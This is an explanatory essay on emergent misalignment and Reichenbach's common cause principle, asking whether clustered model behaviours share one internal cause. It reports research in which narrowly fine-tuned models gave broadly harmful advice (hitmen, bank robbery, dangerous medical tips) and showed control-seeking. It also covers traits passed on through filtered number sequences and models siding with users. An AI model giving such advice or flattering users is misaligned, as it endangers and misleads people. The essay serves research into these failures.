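# Do stable patterns in a trained model's outputs need a shared internal cause?

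## Stable patterns in what models output, and what it means to explain them

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its developers train it on examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour, and the trained model ends up with patterns of behaviour that nobody specified. For example, it may flatter users on every subject, or make the same mistake however a question is worded. Someone who notices a striking pattern like this may guess that one thing inside the model produces it. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have methods for checking such guesses, and philosophers of science have long argued about when such guesses are reasonable.

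A model trained only to give bad medical advice can also give harmful answers on other subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, print a typical training example in which a parent writes that a child has swallowed a cleaning product, and the assistant recommends three tablespoons of vinegar in case it was bleach. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, only on harmful medical advice. They then gave it 168 prompts from outside that domain, eight times each, and had a second language model grade the answers. It graded 360 of the 1,344 answers (26.8%) as coherent and clearly harmful. Betley and colleagues give examples of such answers from models with several kinds of narrow training, including suggestions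 that a bored user look for expired pills that cause wooziness and that a user tired of her husband hire a hitman.

Researchers call this pattern emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, taught the model one narrow thing but changed its behaviour on many subjects.

### How a language model computes an output

The model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 of them, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Each layer contains 16 attention heads, and each head computes a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier positions in the text. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to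 the vector that came in, so a running total builds up from layer to layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the running total after layer $\ell$ and each $\Delta$ is what one of the two operations adds. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into one score for every token in the vocabulary, 151,643 of them in this model, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities.

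A separate rule outside the network then picks the token, typically by taking the most probable one or, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes, by sampling, which means drawing a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Haseeb and Tahir sampled from the probabilities without sharpening or flattening them, so the same prompt could get a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on another. The pattern is therefore in how often harmful answers come up, which their 26.8% measures.

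A model's weights are its stored parameters, about three billion here, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the numbers it computes in turning a prompt into an output, and it computes them anew each time it runs.

Training changes the weights. In pre-training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The pre-training data for the Qwen2.5 series came to 18 trillion tokens. The Qwen Team then trained the models on over a million examples of instructions and good responses, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Haseeb and Tahir's medical fine-tuning was much smaller, with 397 updates of 16 examples each. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. The fine-tuned model has the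 same layers and heads as before, and a prompt about boredom passes through them in the same order. The added weights change the activations and therefore the final probabilities.

### Regularities and their range

A stable regularity is a pattern linking a model's inputs to its outputs that persists across a stated range of changes in wording, topic, sampling or training run. Its range of stability is the set of changes across which someone has shown that it persists. The definition requires a stated range because most claims about what a model "tends to do" leave it out.

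Emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, and it varies with the choice of questions, their format and their subject. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original experiments found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Models that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of Python code, including some models that had seemed aligned under ordinary questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a model trained on wrong career advice misbehaved most on questions about safety and harm, and less often on everyday interpersonal ones.

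The range can also shrink in ways that a standard test misses. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which further training on harmless data removed the misalignment on generic evaluations but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training context. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises the strongest doubts. Its experiments reproduced the effect, but the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but the experimenters traced most of that improvement to a difference in response length. These results don't make the pattern unreal, but they do mean that the claim "the model is broadly misaligned" is incomplete unless it specifies the questions, the format and the training data.

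Regularities also differ in what they connect. The simplest kind is one behaviour across many inputs. For example, a language model given the sequence A B A B A can predict B, with many different tokens in place of the letters. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses this example because researchers have found attention heads that produce much of this behaviour. Some locate an earlier A, and others retrieve the token that followed it.

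Another kind of regularity is a set of behaviours that occur together in one model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Their 44 test prompts also cover health, dangerous activities, power-seeking and vulnerable users, so a high score reflects several kinds of harm. But the cluster does not include every bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code typically still refuse openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests do not show the broad misalignment. A proposed cause therefore has to explain which bad behaviours occur together and which do not.

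Finally, a pattern may recur across models. Emergent misalignment has appeared in chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, which come from three different companies. These models cannot literally share an internal cause, because no activation inside a Llama model can affect what a Gemma model outputs. At most, each model has a similar part that does a similar job, or the models had something in common in their training. The pattern may also be less uniform than its single name suggests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites the observation that training on insecure code tends to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, whereas training on incorrect advice produces directly harmful recommendations.

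### Tracing an output and explaining a pattern

Any single answer can always be explained in a sense. The model's weights and arithmetic are fixed, so anyone with the weights and the hardware can record every intermediate number, along with the random draws that picked the tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, apart from a final rescaling, a candidate token's score is the sum of one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the input vector. For Qwen2.5-3B, that makes 576 + 36 + 1 = 613 terms per score. An answer of 600 tokens, the longest that Haseeb and Tahir allowed, has about 368,000 terms for the scores of the chosen tokens alone.

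Few people would accept a complete mathematical description of a model as the reason why it gives advice about hitmen after being fine-tuned on medical data. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, hold that such a description would, on its own, be useless as an explanation of the model's behaviour. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the same point about complete knowledge of a network's low-level components. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that a full causal account is too large to use, so an explanation has to distil it.

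Size is only part of it, though. A trace can be short enough to read at a glance and still fail to explain. Consider a function of three lines, which takes a whole number n:

```
a = n * n
b = a + n
return b
```

A program that sets a to n * n and then returns b = a + n gives 12 for 3, 56 for 7 and 110 for 10. Its output is even for every whole number n. The complete trace for 7 is that a is 49 and b is 56, but even a million such traces wouldn't explain why the next output has to be even. It has to be even because n * n + n equals n * (n + 1), the product of two consecutive whole numbers, one of which is always even. This explanation also shows where the pattern stops, because it applies only to whole numbers. An input of 0.5, for example, returns 0.75.

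*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts the view, from the philosopher James Woodward and others, that explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it, and so being able to answer questions about how things would have gone under other conditions. The argument about neighbours can answer such questions because it covers every run, including those nobody has tried, while a trace covers only the run that happened.

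A function that sets a to n * n and returns 2 * a also has only even outputs, but here one step is responsible. The doubling makes the output even whatever whole number the first line produces. In the three-line function, no single step guarantees this, and the outputs are even because of how the first two lines combine. If the first line is changed to a = n + 1, every output becomes odd, even though the addition in the second line is unchanged.

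Both functions show the same regularity and both allow a perfect trace. Every output a computer calculates has some internal cause, so this fact doesn't distinguish one model from another. It is a different claim that a whole pattern has a shared internal cause, meaning one part or state of the model, smaller than the whole model, that produces several of its behaviours. That claim is true of the doubling function and false of the other function. For a trained network, we need experiments to find out whether it is true.

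It is less obvious what counts as a "part" in a network than in three lines of code. A part might be an attention head, a group of heads, or a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across thousands of activations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that a network has one true decomposition, and hold that the useful level of description depends on the goal, such as controlling outputs or understanding generalisation. That seems right, but once someone has named a part, at whatever level, it is still a matter of fact whether that part makes the predicted difference to the behaviours it is supposed to cause.

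An explanation may also be compact without naming a part. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) uses the example of bird flight, which one account explains by the aerodynamics of lift and another by feathers, muscles and bones. The argument about neighbouring numbers is like the aerodynamic account. It explains the pattern fully, even though no single step in the function makes the numbers even.

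### Four things that "why does it do that?" may ask for

Someone who asks why GPT-4o, after training on bad car advice, tells a user to rob a bank could be asking for an internal mechanism, meaning a set of parts and operations organised so that they produce the behaviour together. The standard example is the attention heads that continue the sequence A B A B A with B. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that even this explanation is partial, because a full path from input to output would also have to include how the model identifies the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier B to the prediction.

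If the same question is about training history, the useful evidence comes from comparing training sets. Wang and colleagues ran matched versions of their experiment with correct advice, and broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but added a user who explicitly asks for it, for instance for teaching purposes, and again the effect did not appear to any similar degree. So what the examples imply about the assistant's intent seems to matter as well as their content. Sometimes an explanation also has to include where the training data came from, because the cause isn't visible in the data themselves. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and the experimenters removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining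 sequences could still make another model misaligned, though a reader would see only numbers in them.

The questioner may instead want to know which features of the input trigger the behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues describe the basic procedure, called input attribution, in which researchers delete a token from the prompt and measure how far the probability of the output falls. The Python experiment does something similar for whole formats. This type of answer identifies what in the prompt the output depends on, but doesn't explain how the model turns the prompt into the output.

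The remaining option is to explain a pattern by a general law that covers it. The Qwen Team fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate the best training settings to model size and amount of data, using models from 44 million to 14 billion parameters. They then used these laws to choose settings for new models, without any account of what happens inside a model. A rougher law would be that models fine-tuned on narrow harmful advice tend to become harmful more broadly, and it would apply to any model fine-tuned that way. Philosophers disagree about whether showing that a case fits a regularity explains the case. Millière and Buckner contrast this approach with mechanistic explanation, which shows how the regularity arises and so where one could intervene to change it. The law may be enough for prediction.

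All four answers can be correct at once, and much confusion comes from taking one as proof of another. Here, the easy mistake is to infer a shared mechanism from a shared history. Training on bad medical advice caused everything that changed in Haseeb and Tahir's model, but that doesn't show that the harmful answers have a single cause inside the trained model. The 397 updates may have shifted one internal quantity on which all the harmful answers depend, or hundreds of quantities with nothing in common except the data that changed them.

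## The common cause principle and how it applies to a trained model

If both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, most people check the fuse before considering that both bulbs may have burned out by chance. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes this example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who drew from it the general rule that two events have a common cause if they occur together more often than chance would produce and neither causes the other. People rely on this rule when they find that the models that flatter users also tend to give dangerous advice, and conclude that one thing inside those models produces both behaviours.

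Reichenbach stated the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. A single coincidence is not enough to apply it. Weslake (2005), in *Common Causes and The Direction of Causation*, points out that Reichenbach's formal version concerns repeated coincidences, so it needs probabilities.

### Four conditions on a common cause

Two events A and B are positively correlated when $p(A \wedge B) > p(A)\,p(B)$, which means that they occur together more often than two unconnected events with the same probabilities would. Suppose that neither causes the other. According to the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) states it, there is then an earlier event C that causes both and meets four conditions:

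$$
\begin{aligned}
p(A \wedge B \mid C) &= p(A \mid C)\,p(B \mid C)\\
p(A \wedge B \mid \neg C) &= p(A \mid \neg C)\,p(B \mid \neg C)\\
p(A \mid C) &> p(A \mid \neg C)\\
p(B \mid C) &> p(B \mid \neg C)
\end{aligned}
$$

The vertical bar means "given", and ¬C means that C does not occur. Under the first two conditions, C screens off A from B: for someone who already knows whether C occurred, learning about A gives no further information about B. Under the other two, C makes each event more probable. The four together entail the correlation, and a little algebra gives its size:

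$$p(A \wedge B) - p(A)\,p(B) = p(C)\,[1-p(C)]\,[p(A \mid C)-p(A \mid \neg C)]\,[p(B \mid C)-p(B \mid \neg C)]$$

Reichenbach illustrates the principle with a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady occasionally fall ill, and tend to do so on the same night because they usually eat together and the food is sometimes tainted. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it isn't. Each actor's overall probability of illness is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. Both fall ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the food is tainted and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it isn't, so the overall probability that both are ill is 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.073. If their illnesses were independent, that probability would be 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289. The difference is 0.0441, which matches the formula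 (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7).

If both actors are ill tonight, the probability that they ate tainted food is 0.064/0.073, or about 0.877. So the inference is usually correct, but roughly one double illness in eight is a coincidence.

The same numbers can be applied to trained models. In this invented example, a laboratory fine-tunes 1,000 copies of one model on different data sets and tests each copy for two unwanted behaviours, flattering users and giving dangerous medical advice. In 100 of the copies, fine-tuning has strengthened one particular direction in the activations. Of these, 80 flatter users, 80 give dangerous advice and 64 do both. Of the other 900, 90 flatter users, 90 give dangerous advice and 9 do both. In total, 170 copies show each behaviour and 73 show both, compared with about 29 expected if the two behaviours were independent.

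The strengthened direction is a common cause in Reichenbach's sense, but 9 of the 73 copies with both behaviours don't have it. A researcher who examined one of those nine would not find the shared cause, even though it exists in the population. The encyclopedia uses the troupe to show that the principle lets us infer a type of cause from a correlation, but not that this cause was at work on a particular occasion.

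### What the probabilities range over

The probabilities range over nights in the troupe example and over copies of a model in the invented one. Most claims about a hidden trait concern a single model, though, so the probabilities range over prompts and the answers sampled from that model. This difference matters because the formula contains the term $p(C)\,[1-p(C)]$, which is zero for anything that is always present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes this point about the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of atoms. The philosopher Wesley Salmon had presented the argument as an inference to a common cause, but atoms are always present, so they cannot give rise to a correlation. A model's weights likewise stay the same while it answers prompts, so they can't explain why two behaviours appear in response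 to the same prompts and are absent from the rest.

A narrow test can hide a real common cause in the same way. If the laboratory had tested only the 100 copies with the strengthened direction, it would have found 80 that flatter, 80 that give dangerous advice and 64 that do both. Since 64 is the number expected if the two behaviours were independent, the data would show no correlation, even though the direction is the main reason for both behaviours in these copies.

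Some of the most striking patterns are therefore not correlations. A model that flatters users at the same rate on every subject shows a constant, and that alone doesn't bring it under the principle. The encyclopedia's supplement gives a parallel from biology. The bones of human hands, bat wings and whale fins are similar, which is a good reason to infer a common ancestor, but the similarity is not a correlation in the probabilistic sense. Haseeb and Tahir's figure of 26.8% harmful answers is likewise one rate for one model. To find a correlation, researchers have to specify what varies, which may be the prompts or the models.

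If the models vary, their weights are too easy to find as a common cause, because they screen off any two behaviours in separate conversations, even behaviours that depend on entirely different parts of the network. Suppose we ask each of many models two questions in separate conversations, with fresh random draws for each. Across the models, a harmful answer to the first question may well be correlated with a harmful answer to the second. But given one model's weights, each answer has a fixed probability of being harmful, and nothing in one conversation affects the other. The two probabilities therefore multiply, as screening off requires. This would hold even if one group of attention heads produced flattery, another group produced dangerous advice, and the two behaviours were correlated only because the same training data happened to alter both groups.

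In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Arntzenius (2010) raises the general form of this problem. In a deterministic system, each of two correlated events is preceded by a state that occurs exactly when the event will follow. Together, the two states screen off the correlation, though nobody would naturally call the combination a common cause. He concludes that the principle is trivial in a deterministic world if any condition can count as a common cause, however scattered and unnatural. For trained models, then, the principle is informative only when someone proposes a factor smaller than the weights, such as a direction or a group of heads, and specifies the prompts or models over which it varies.

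There may be no common cause. Arntzenius describes a flock of birds that turns almost as one. The birds might all be following a leader, or there might be no leader, with each bird reacting to its surroundings while staying close to its neighbours. Without a leader, only a description of nearly the whole flock would screen off one bird's movements from another's. He thinks we treat such systems as single units and don't ask for a common cause of what their parts do.

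A correlation may also have more than one common cause. In another of his examples, two unrelated commuters, Harry and Johnny, both avoid the 8 a.m. train when it is full or has no diner car. Their choices are correlated, and knowing only whether the train was full does not remove the correlation, because the diner car still affects both choices. The correlation disappears only when we know both whether the train was full and whether it had a diner car. A direction that fails to screen off two behaviours in a model may therefore still be one of their common causes, though the failure is evidence that it is not the only one.

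### Counterexamples, and what they look like in models

Philosophers have proposed many cases in which two events are correlated, neither causes the other, and no common cause screens them off. The hardest cases come from quantum mechanics, but they have little bearing on the numbers inside a computer, because anyone can record those numbers together in one run. The more ordinary cases are closer to what happens when people test models.

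Elliott Sober's example concerns the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain, both of which have risen for centuries. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's illustrative figures:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

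Both quantities are above their averages in years 5 to 8 and below them in years 1 to 4. In a year picked at random, each is above average with probability 1/2, and both are above average with probability 1/2 instead of the 1/4 that independence would give. Sober holds that each rises for its own reasons. The same can happen with the scores of eight successively released models on chess and on translating Welsh. If both scores rise with release date, they will be correlated whether or not the two skills have anything in common inside a model. Correlations between benchmark scores often arise at least partly in this way.

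According to San Pedro, Kevin Hoover defends the principle by arguing that the table shows an association in a sample, not a correlation between probabilities. The 2020 encyclopedia entry explains this with an urn. Frequencies are a guide to probabilities when each draw is independent of the last, but this year's sea level is not independent of last year's. Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation may be genuine and attributes it to mixing populations. Two quantities can be independent within an early period and within a late one, yet correlated in the pooled data. Arntzenius would apply the principle to the chances of moving from one year's value to the next, where this year's bread price is independent of the sea level given last year's bread price. Hofer-Szabó suggests that picking the year is itself the common cause.

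Hoover and Steel published their replies in 2003. Sober had already argued, in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), that earlier attempts to save the principle fail. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, examines then-recent defences, finds problems with them and proposes a different version of the principle. The encyclopedia points out an awkward consequence of Hoover's reply. A ban on data of this kind might also exclude the theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. People who study models don't need to settle the dispute. On all these accounts, including Sober's, the correlation between the two scores is no reason to look for a shared part inside any of the models, because it is screened off by release date, which is not part of a network.

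Overlapping events are a different kind of case. Suppose that darts land at random on a board, and that region A lies inside region B. Every dart that hits A also hits B, so the two events are correlated. If the throw is truly random, nothing earlier screens them off. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to distinct events, a restriction David Lewis had already needed for his own theory of causation. According to the encyclopedia, "distinct" is hard to define. If A and B only partly overlap, but by a great deal, they also seem insufficiently distinct. But in a diagram whose areas represent probabilities, any two correlated events overlap more than independent ones would.

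In models, the obvious counterpart is two tests that share questions. A less obvious one is a score defined partly in terms of another score. Forster (2014), in *The Principle of Common Cause*, a review of a book on the subject, constructs a correlation by defining one event in terms of another, and the same can be done with a model's scores. Suppose that a model sounds confident in 80% of its answers, is right in 50%, and that the two are independent. An answer counts as "well judged" if the model was confident and right or unconfident and wrong. Half the answers are then well judged (40% + 10%), but 40% are both well judged and right, compared with 25% if the two were independent. This correlation comes entirely from the definition, so there is no reason to look for its cause inside the model.

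Nancy Cartwright's counterexample is a factory that makes a chemical for treating sewage. Once the process starts, it yields the chemical with probability 0.8, and it releases a pollutant when, and only when, it yields the chemical. The two therefore occur together with probability 0.8. If they were independent once the process had started, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so starting the process causes both but does not screen them off from each other. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Cartwright keeps the idea of common causes but thinks Reichenbach's definition is too narrow, because it assumes that a cause produces each of its effects independently of the other.

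A language model that samples its tokens can closely resemble this factory. Suppose that, given one particular prompt, a model begins its reply with "Sure" in 80% of runs and then always gives dangerous instructions in a cheerful tone, while in the other 20% it refuses in a sober tone. Danger and cheerfulness are then correlated even given the prompt and the weights. But the program can store its random draws, and the correlation disappears once we know the first token. So Glymour's kind of reply succeeds here, but the common cause is a word in the answer, and that word may produce the two behaviours through separate parts of the network.

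The last case, from Salmon, involves a conserved quantity. A 2 kg brick falls and breaks in two. If one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg. If the break is truly random, no earlier event determines either weight, so none screens off the correlation between them. Bas van Fraassen, who rejects the demand that every correlation have a common cause, gives a similar example with a decaying particle. According to the encyclopedia, the case requires both chance and conservation, which are never combined in classical physics but are in quantum mechanics on some interpretations. Arntzenius says the principle holds where everything is deterministic, but only in the trivial sense that the full prior state makes everything else irrelevant.

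Limits on a model's output work like the weight of the brick. If a model must divide exactly 600 tokens between its reasoning and its final answer, it uses more than 450 tokens for reasoning whenever it uses fewer than 150 for the answer, and vice versa. If the random draws are recorded, the whole computation determines both lengths, but the limit ties long reasoning to short answers and would do so in any model.

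### One hidden trait behind one correlation, or behind several

*On Reichenbach's common cause principle and Reichenbach's notion of common cause* (Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó, 1999) proves that the four conditions never rule out the claim that a hidden trait is responsible for a given correlation. A probability space is a collection of possible events with a probability for each, and it may contain no event that meets the conditions for that correlation. But one can always enlarge the space, without changing any of the original probabilities, so that it does contain one.

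Their proof makes two copies of every possible outcome and divides the outcome's probability between them. The division depends on whether both events occur, only the first, only the second, or neither. With the right division for each case, the two events are independent among the first copies and among the second copies. The event "the outcome is a first copy" then meets all four conditions.

Applied to the invented population, the proof amounts to sticking labels on models. Of the 1,000 copies, 73 show both behaviours, 97 only flatter, 97 only give dangerous advice and 733 do neither. Whatever is really going on inside them, someone can attach the label "has the hidden trait" to some of each group so that the label screens off the two behaviours. There are many ways to do it, because the equations leave two numbers free. Here are three, calculated from the formulas in the proof and rounded:

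| Copies with the supposed trait | Rate of each behaviour with it | Rate of each behaviour without it | Copies that show both: with trait / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 11.7% | 60 / 13 |
| 100 | 80% | 10% | 64 / 9 |
| 288 | 50% | 3.6% | 72 / 1 |

All three fit the behavioural data perfectly. In the first, the trait is rare but always produces both behaviours, and in the last it is common but gives each behaviour only a 50% chance. So finding that a single hidden trait fits a correlation between two behaviours is no evidence that the trait exists, let alone that it has the strength someone has estimated. *Causation, Measurement Relevance and No-conspiracy in EPR* (2009) also interprets the theorem as a proof that common causes "cannot be ruled out". The 2020 encyclopedia entry adds that the principle is unfalsifiable if it consists only of the four conditions, and that an enlarged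 probability space supports it only if that space is part of a scientific theory supported by evidence. For a trained model, the added event would have to correspond to something researchers can find in the activations.

Hofer-Szabó, Redei and Szabo (2001) proved in *Common-causes are not common common-causes* that two correlations cannot always have the same common cause. For some pairs of correlations, no enlargement of the probability space contains a single event that meets the four conditions for both.

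In another invented population of 1,000 models, two rare behaviours occur in 100 models each and together in 90, while two common behaviours occur in 500 models each and together in 450. By the formulas in the 1999 proof, a common cause of the rare pair's correlation must be present in between 90 and 111 models, and one for the common pair in between 444 and 556. These ranges don't overlap, so no single yes-or-no trait, even a hidden one, can explain both correlations.

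Behaviour alone can therefore refute the claim of one hidden trait if the claim covers four or ten behaviours, though not if it covers only two. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues mention an exception at the end of the 1999 paper. Reichenbach's common cause has only two values, present or absent, but a hidden factor with enough values can account for any classical set of correlations, and for n events $2^n$ values are enough. For four behaviours that is 16 values, one for each combination, and such a factor merely lists what each model does. But even three levels could be enough for the invented population, if the trait is strong in about 100 models, moderate in about 400 and absent from the rest, and only the strong form produces the rare behaviours. Anyone who proposes a trait that comes in degrees, as a direction in the activations does, should therefore state how many levels it has and what each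 level does before testing the claim, because otherwise the claim can be adjusted to fit any result.

### The causal Markov condition

Forster thinks the theorems show less about common causes than their wording suggests, because the four conditions do not define a common cause. They are not sufficient, since they can also hold if A causes C and C causes B, and they are not necessary either. In his example, one fair coin decides whether two lights flash the same colour or different colours, and a second decides whether the left light is green or red. The coins are common causes of the two colours, but the colours are uncorrelated. A part of a network could similarly affect two behaviours in ways that cancel out, so a lack of correlation does not rule out a shared cause.

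Forster prefers the causal Markov condition, which the encyclopedia describes as a modern successor of Reichenbach's principle. Methods for inferring causes from statistics, such as those of Judea Pearl and of Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, are built on it. It starts with a diagram of quantities in which arrows run from direct causes to effects, without loops. The condition is that each quantity, given the values of its direct causes, is independent of everything else in the diagram except its own effects. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one term per quantity:

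$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{direct causes of } x_i)$$

A more general form of Reichenbach's principle follows from this, in which a set of common causes together screens off the correlation. The example of Harry and Johnny is therefore consistent with it. The reverse inference, from an observed independence to a missing arrow, requires a further assumption called faithfulness, that the only independencies are those the diagram implies. Forster's example of the lights violates this assumption.

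Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the Markov condition holds when each quantity is a fixed function of its direct causes and of outside influences that are independent of one another. A neural network nearly fits this description, because each activation is a fixed function of earlier ones and the only outside influences are the prompt and the random draws. The condition holds if a diagram includes every activation and treats the prompt as one quantity, but such a diagram is as large as the network and no more informative than the weights.

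A useful diagram has to replace thousands of activations with a few quantities, and the choice can affect which quantities depend on each other. Arntzenius gives a simple example. Let A and B each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The same situation can be described by the sum D = A + B and the difference E = A − B. If D is 2 or −2, E must be 0, and if D is 0, E must be 2 or −2. So D and E depend on each other, even though A and B do not. Each pair is a mixture of the other (A is half of D + E), so we can't reject D and E as artificial for being mixtures. Directions in a network are likewise weighted sums of activations, so two researchers who describe the same layer by different directions may disagree about whether a common cause screens off what they measure. They need some further reason to prefer one description.

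Even with the right quantities, observed frequencies are compatible with several causal diagrams. If C screens off A from B, then C may cause both, or it may lie on a path from A to B or from B to A. The order of the layers can rule out some of these diagrams, since a later layer can't affect an earlier one while the network computes a single token, but it does not resolve a case that Weslake describes. Suppose an early state of a network causes both flattery and dangerous advice along separate paths, and a direction in a later layer lies only on the path to flattery. This direction screens off the two behaviours from each other and is correlated with both, so it meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions. But it has no effect on the dangerous advice, so changing it would remove the flattery and leave the dangerous advice as frequent as before.

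## Does every stable regularity need an explanation?

People often look for a hidden cause even where the common cause principle does not apply. If a model agrees with its users about taxes, films and arithmetic, it is hard to believe that such a regular pattern just happens. Philosophers have developed this intuition into several arguments, and one invented example is enough to test them. A tester asks a model 200 yes-or-no questions, each in two separate conversations. The user first says that the answer is probably yes in one conversation and probably no in the other. The model gives the same answer both times on 40 questions and changes its answer on the other 160. Of those 160, it sides with the user both times on 150 and against the user both times on 10.

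### The argument from coincidence

In its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. If a persistent correlation had no cause, it would be a coincidence.
2. A coincidence on that scale is very improbable.
3. So the correlation very probably has a cause.

If the stated opinions made no difference in the invented test, a change towards the user would be as likely as a change away. The probability that at least 150 of the 160 changes would be towards the user would then be less than 1 in 10³², so we can rule out chance. And because the tester chose which opinion to state, the stated opinion must be changing the answers.

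The best-known use of the argument concerns atoms. Jean Perrin compared measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen. Coko's *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories* counts thirteen procedures for finding this number, three of them Perrin's own.

Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, describes two seemingly unrelated ways to find N, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. The first uses Brownian motion, the jittering of smoke particles in a gas. An experimenter measures the smoke particles' average kinetic energy and infers that the gas molecules have the same average energy, since the two are in thermal equilibrium. That energy and the molecules' speed give the mass of a molecule, which gives the number of molecules in a mole. The second method passes an electric current through a solution of a silver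 salt. Depositing a mole of silver takes 96,487 coulombs of charge, and dividing this by the charge of one electron, 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, gives 6.02 × 10²³. Salmon thinks that without atoms, the agreement between the two results would be as miraculous as if the number of grapes harvested in California always equaled the number of coffee beans harvested in Brazil.

The strength of premise 2 depends on how far apart the results could have been. Perrin's *Atoms* (1916) compares one value of 68 × 10²² with 59 × 10²², which Robert Millikan had obtained from electrically charged droplets. Suppose, for illustration, that a method unconnected with molecules could have given any result between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁸, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance of its result being within 15% of 68 × 10²² would be about 1.3%, and each further independent agreement would multiply that chance by a similar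 factor.

It matters whether the measurements are independent. Millikan had to correct a formula for the friction on a droplet in air, and he chose the correction's constant so that different droplets would give nearly the same charge. The droplets' agreement with one another is therefore not evidence of anything, though their agreement with other methods is, because he had not adjusted the constant to produce it. But Perrin distrusted the correction and had a colleague, Roux, repeat the work with droplets that he timed in both air and liquid. Roux got 69 × 10²², and Roux's corrections raised Millikan's figure to 65 × 10²². This brought the methods closer together but moved Millikan's figure further from 60.2 × 10²², the value that Salmon's numbers give. Tests of a model can agree too well for similar reasons, for instance if the same people revise each test until it gives the result they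 expect.

Improbability alone doesn't establish the conclusion either. There must also be a rival hypothesis that makes the agreement more likely and isn't far-fetched itself. Van Fraassen (2008) writes in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that Peter Achinstein's reconstruction of Perrin's reasoning therefore includes a minimum prior probability for the atomic hypothesis.

Coko distinguishes two kinds of argument that philosophers often conflate. Arguments from invariance rely on a result staying the same when the experimental setting changes. Arguments from concordance, such as Perrin's case for atoms, rely on independent procedures producing the same result. If the tester rewords the 200 questions and the model still agrees with users, the result is invariant. This is much less surprising than concordance, since the same weights are processing similar text.

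The kind of cause the argument establishes also matters. Salmon acknowledges that the common cause in Perrin's case is a constant underlying structure rather than an event. In the invented test, the argument shows that the user's words affect the answers, but not that a single part of the network is responsible, since the same training can shape many separate parts. Premise 1 is therefore false if "cause" means a single internal part.

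### Van Fraassen's reply and the realist answer

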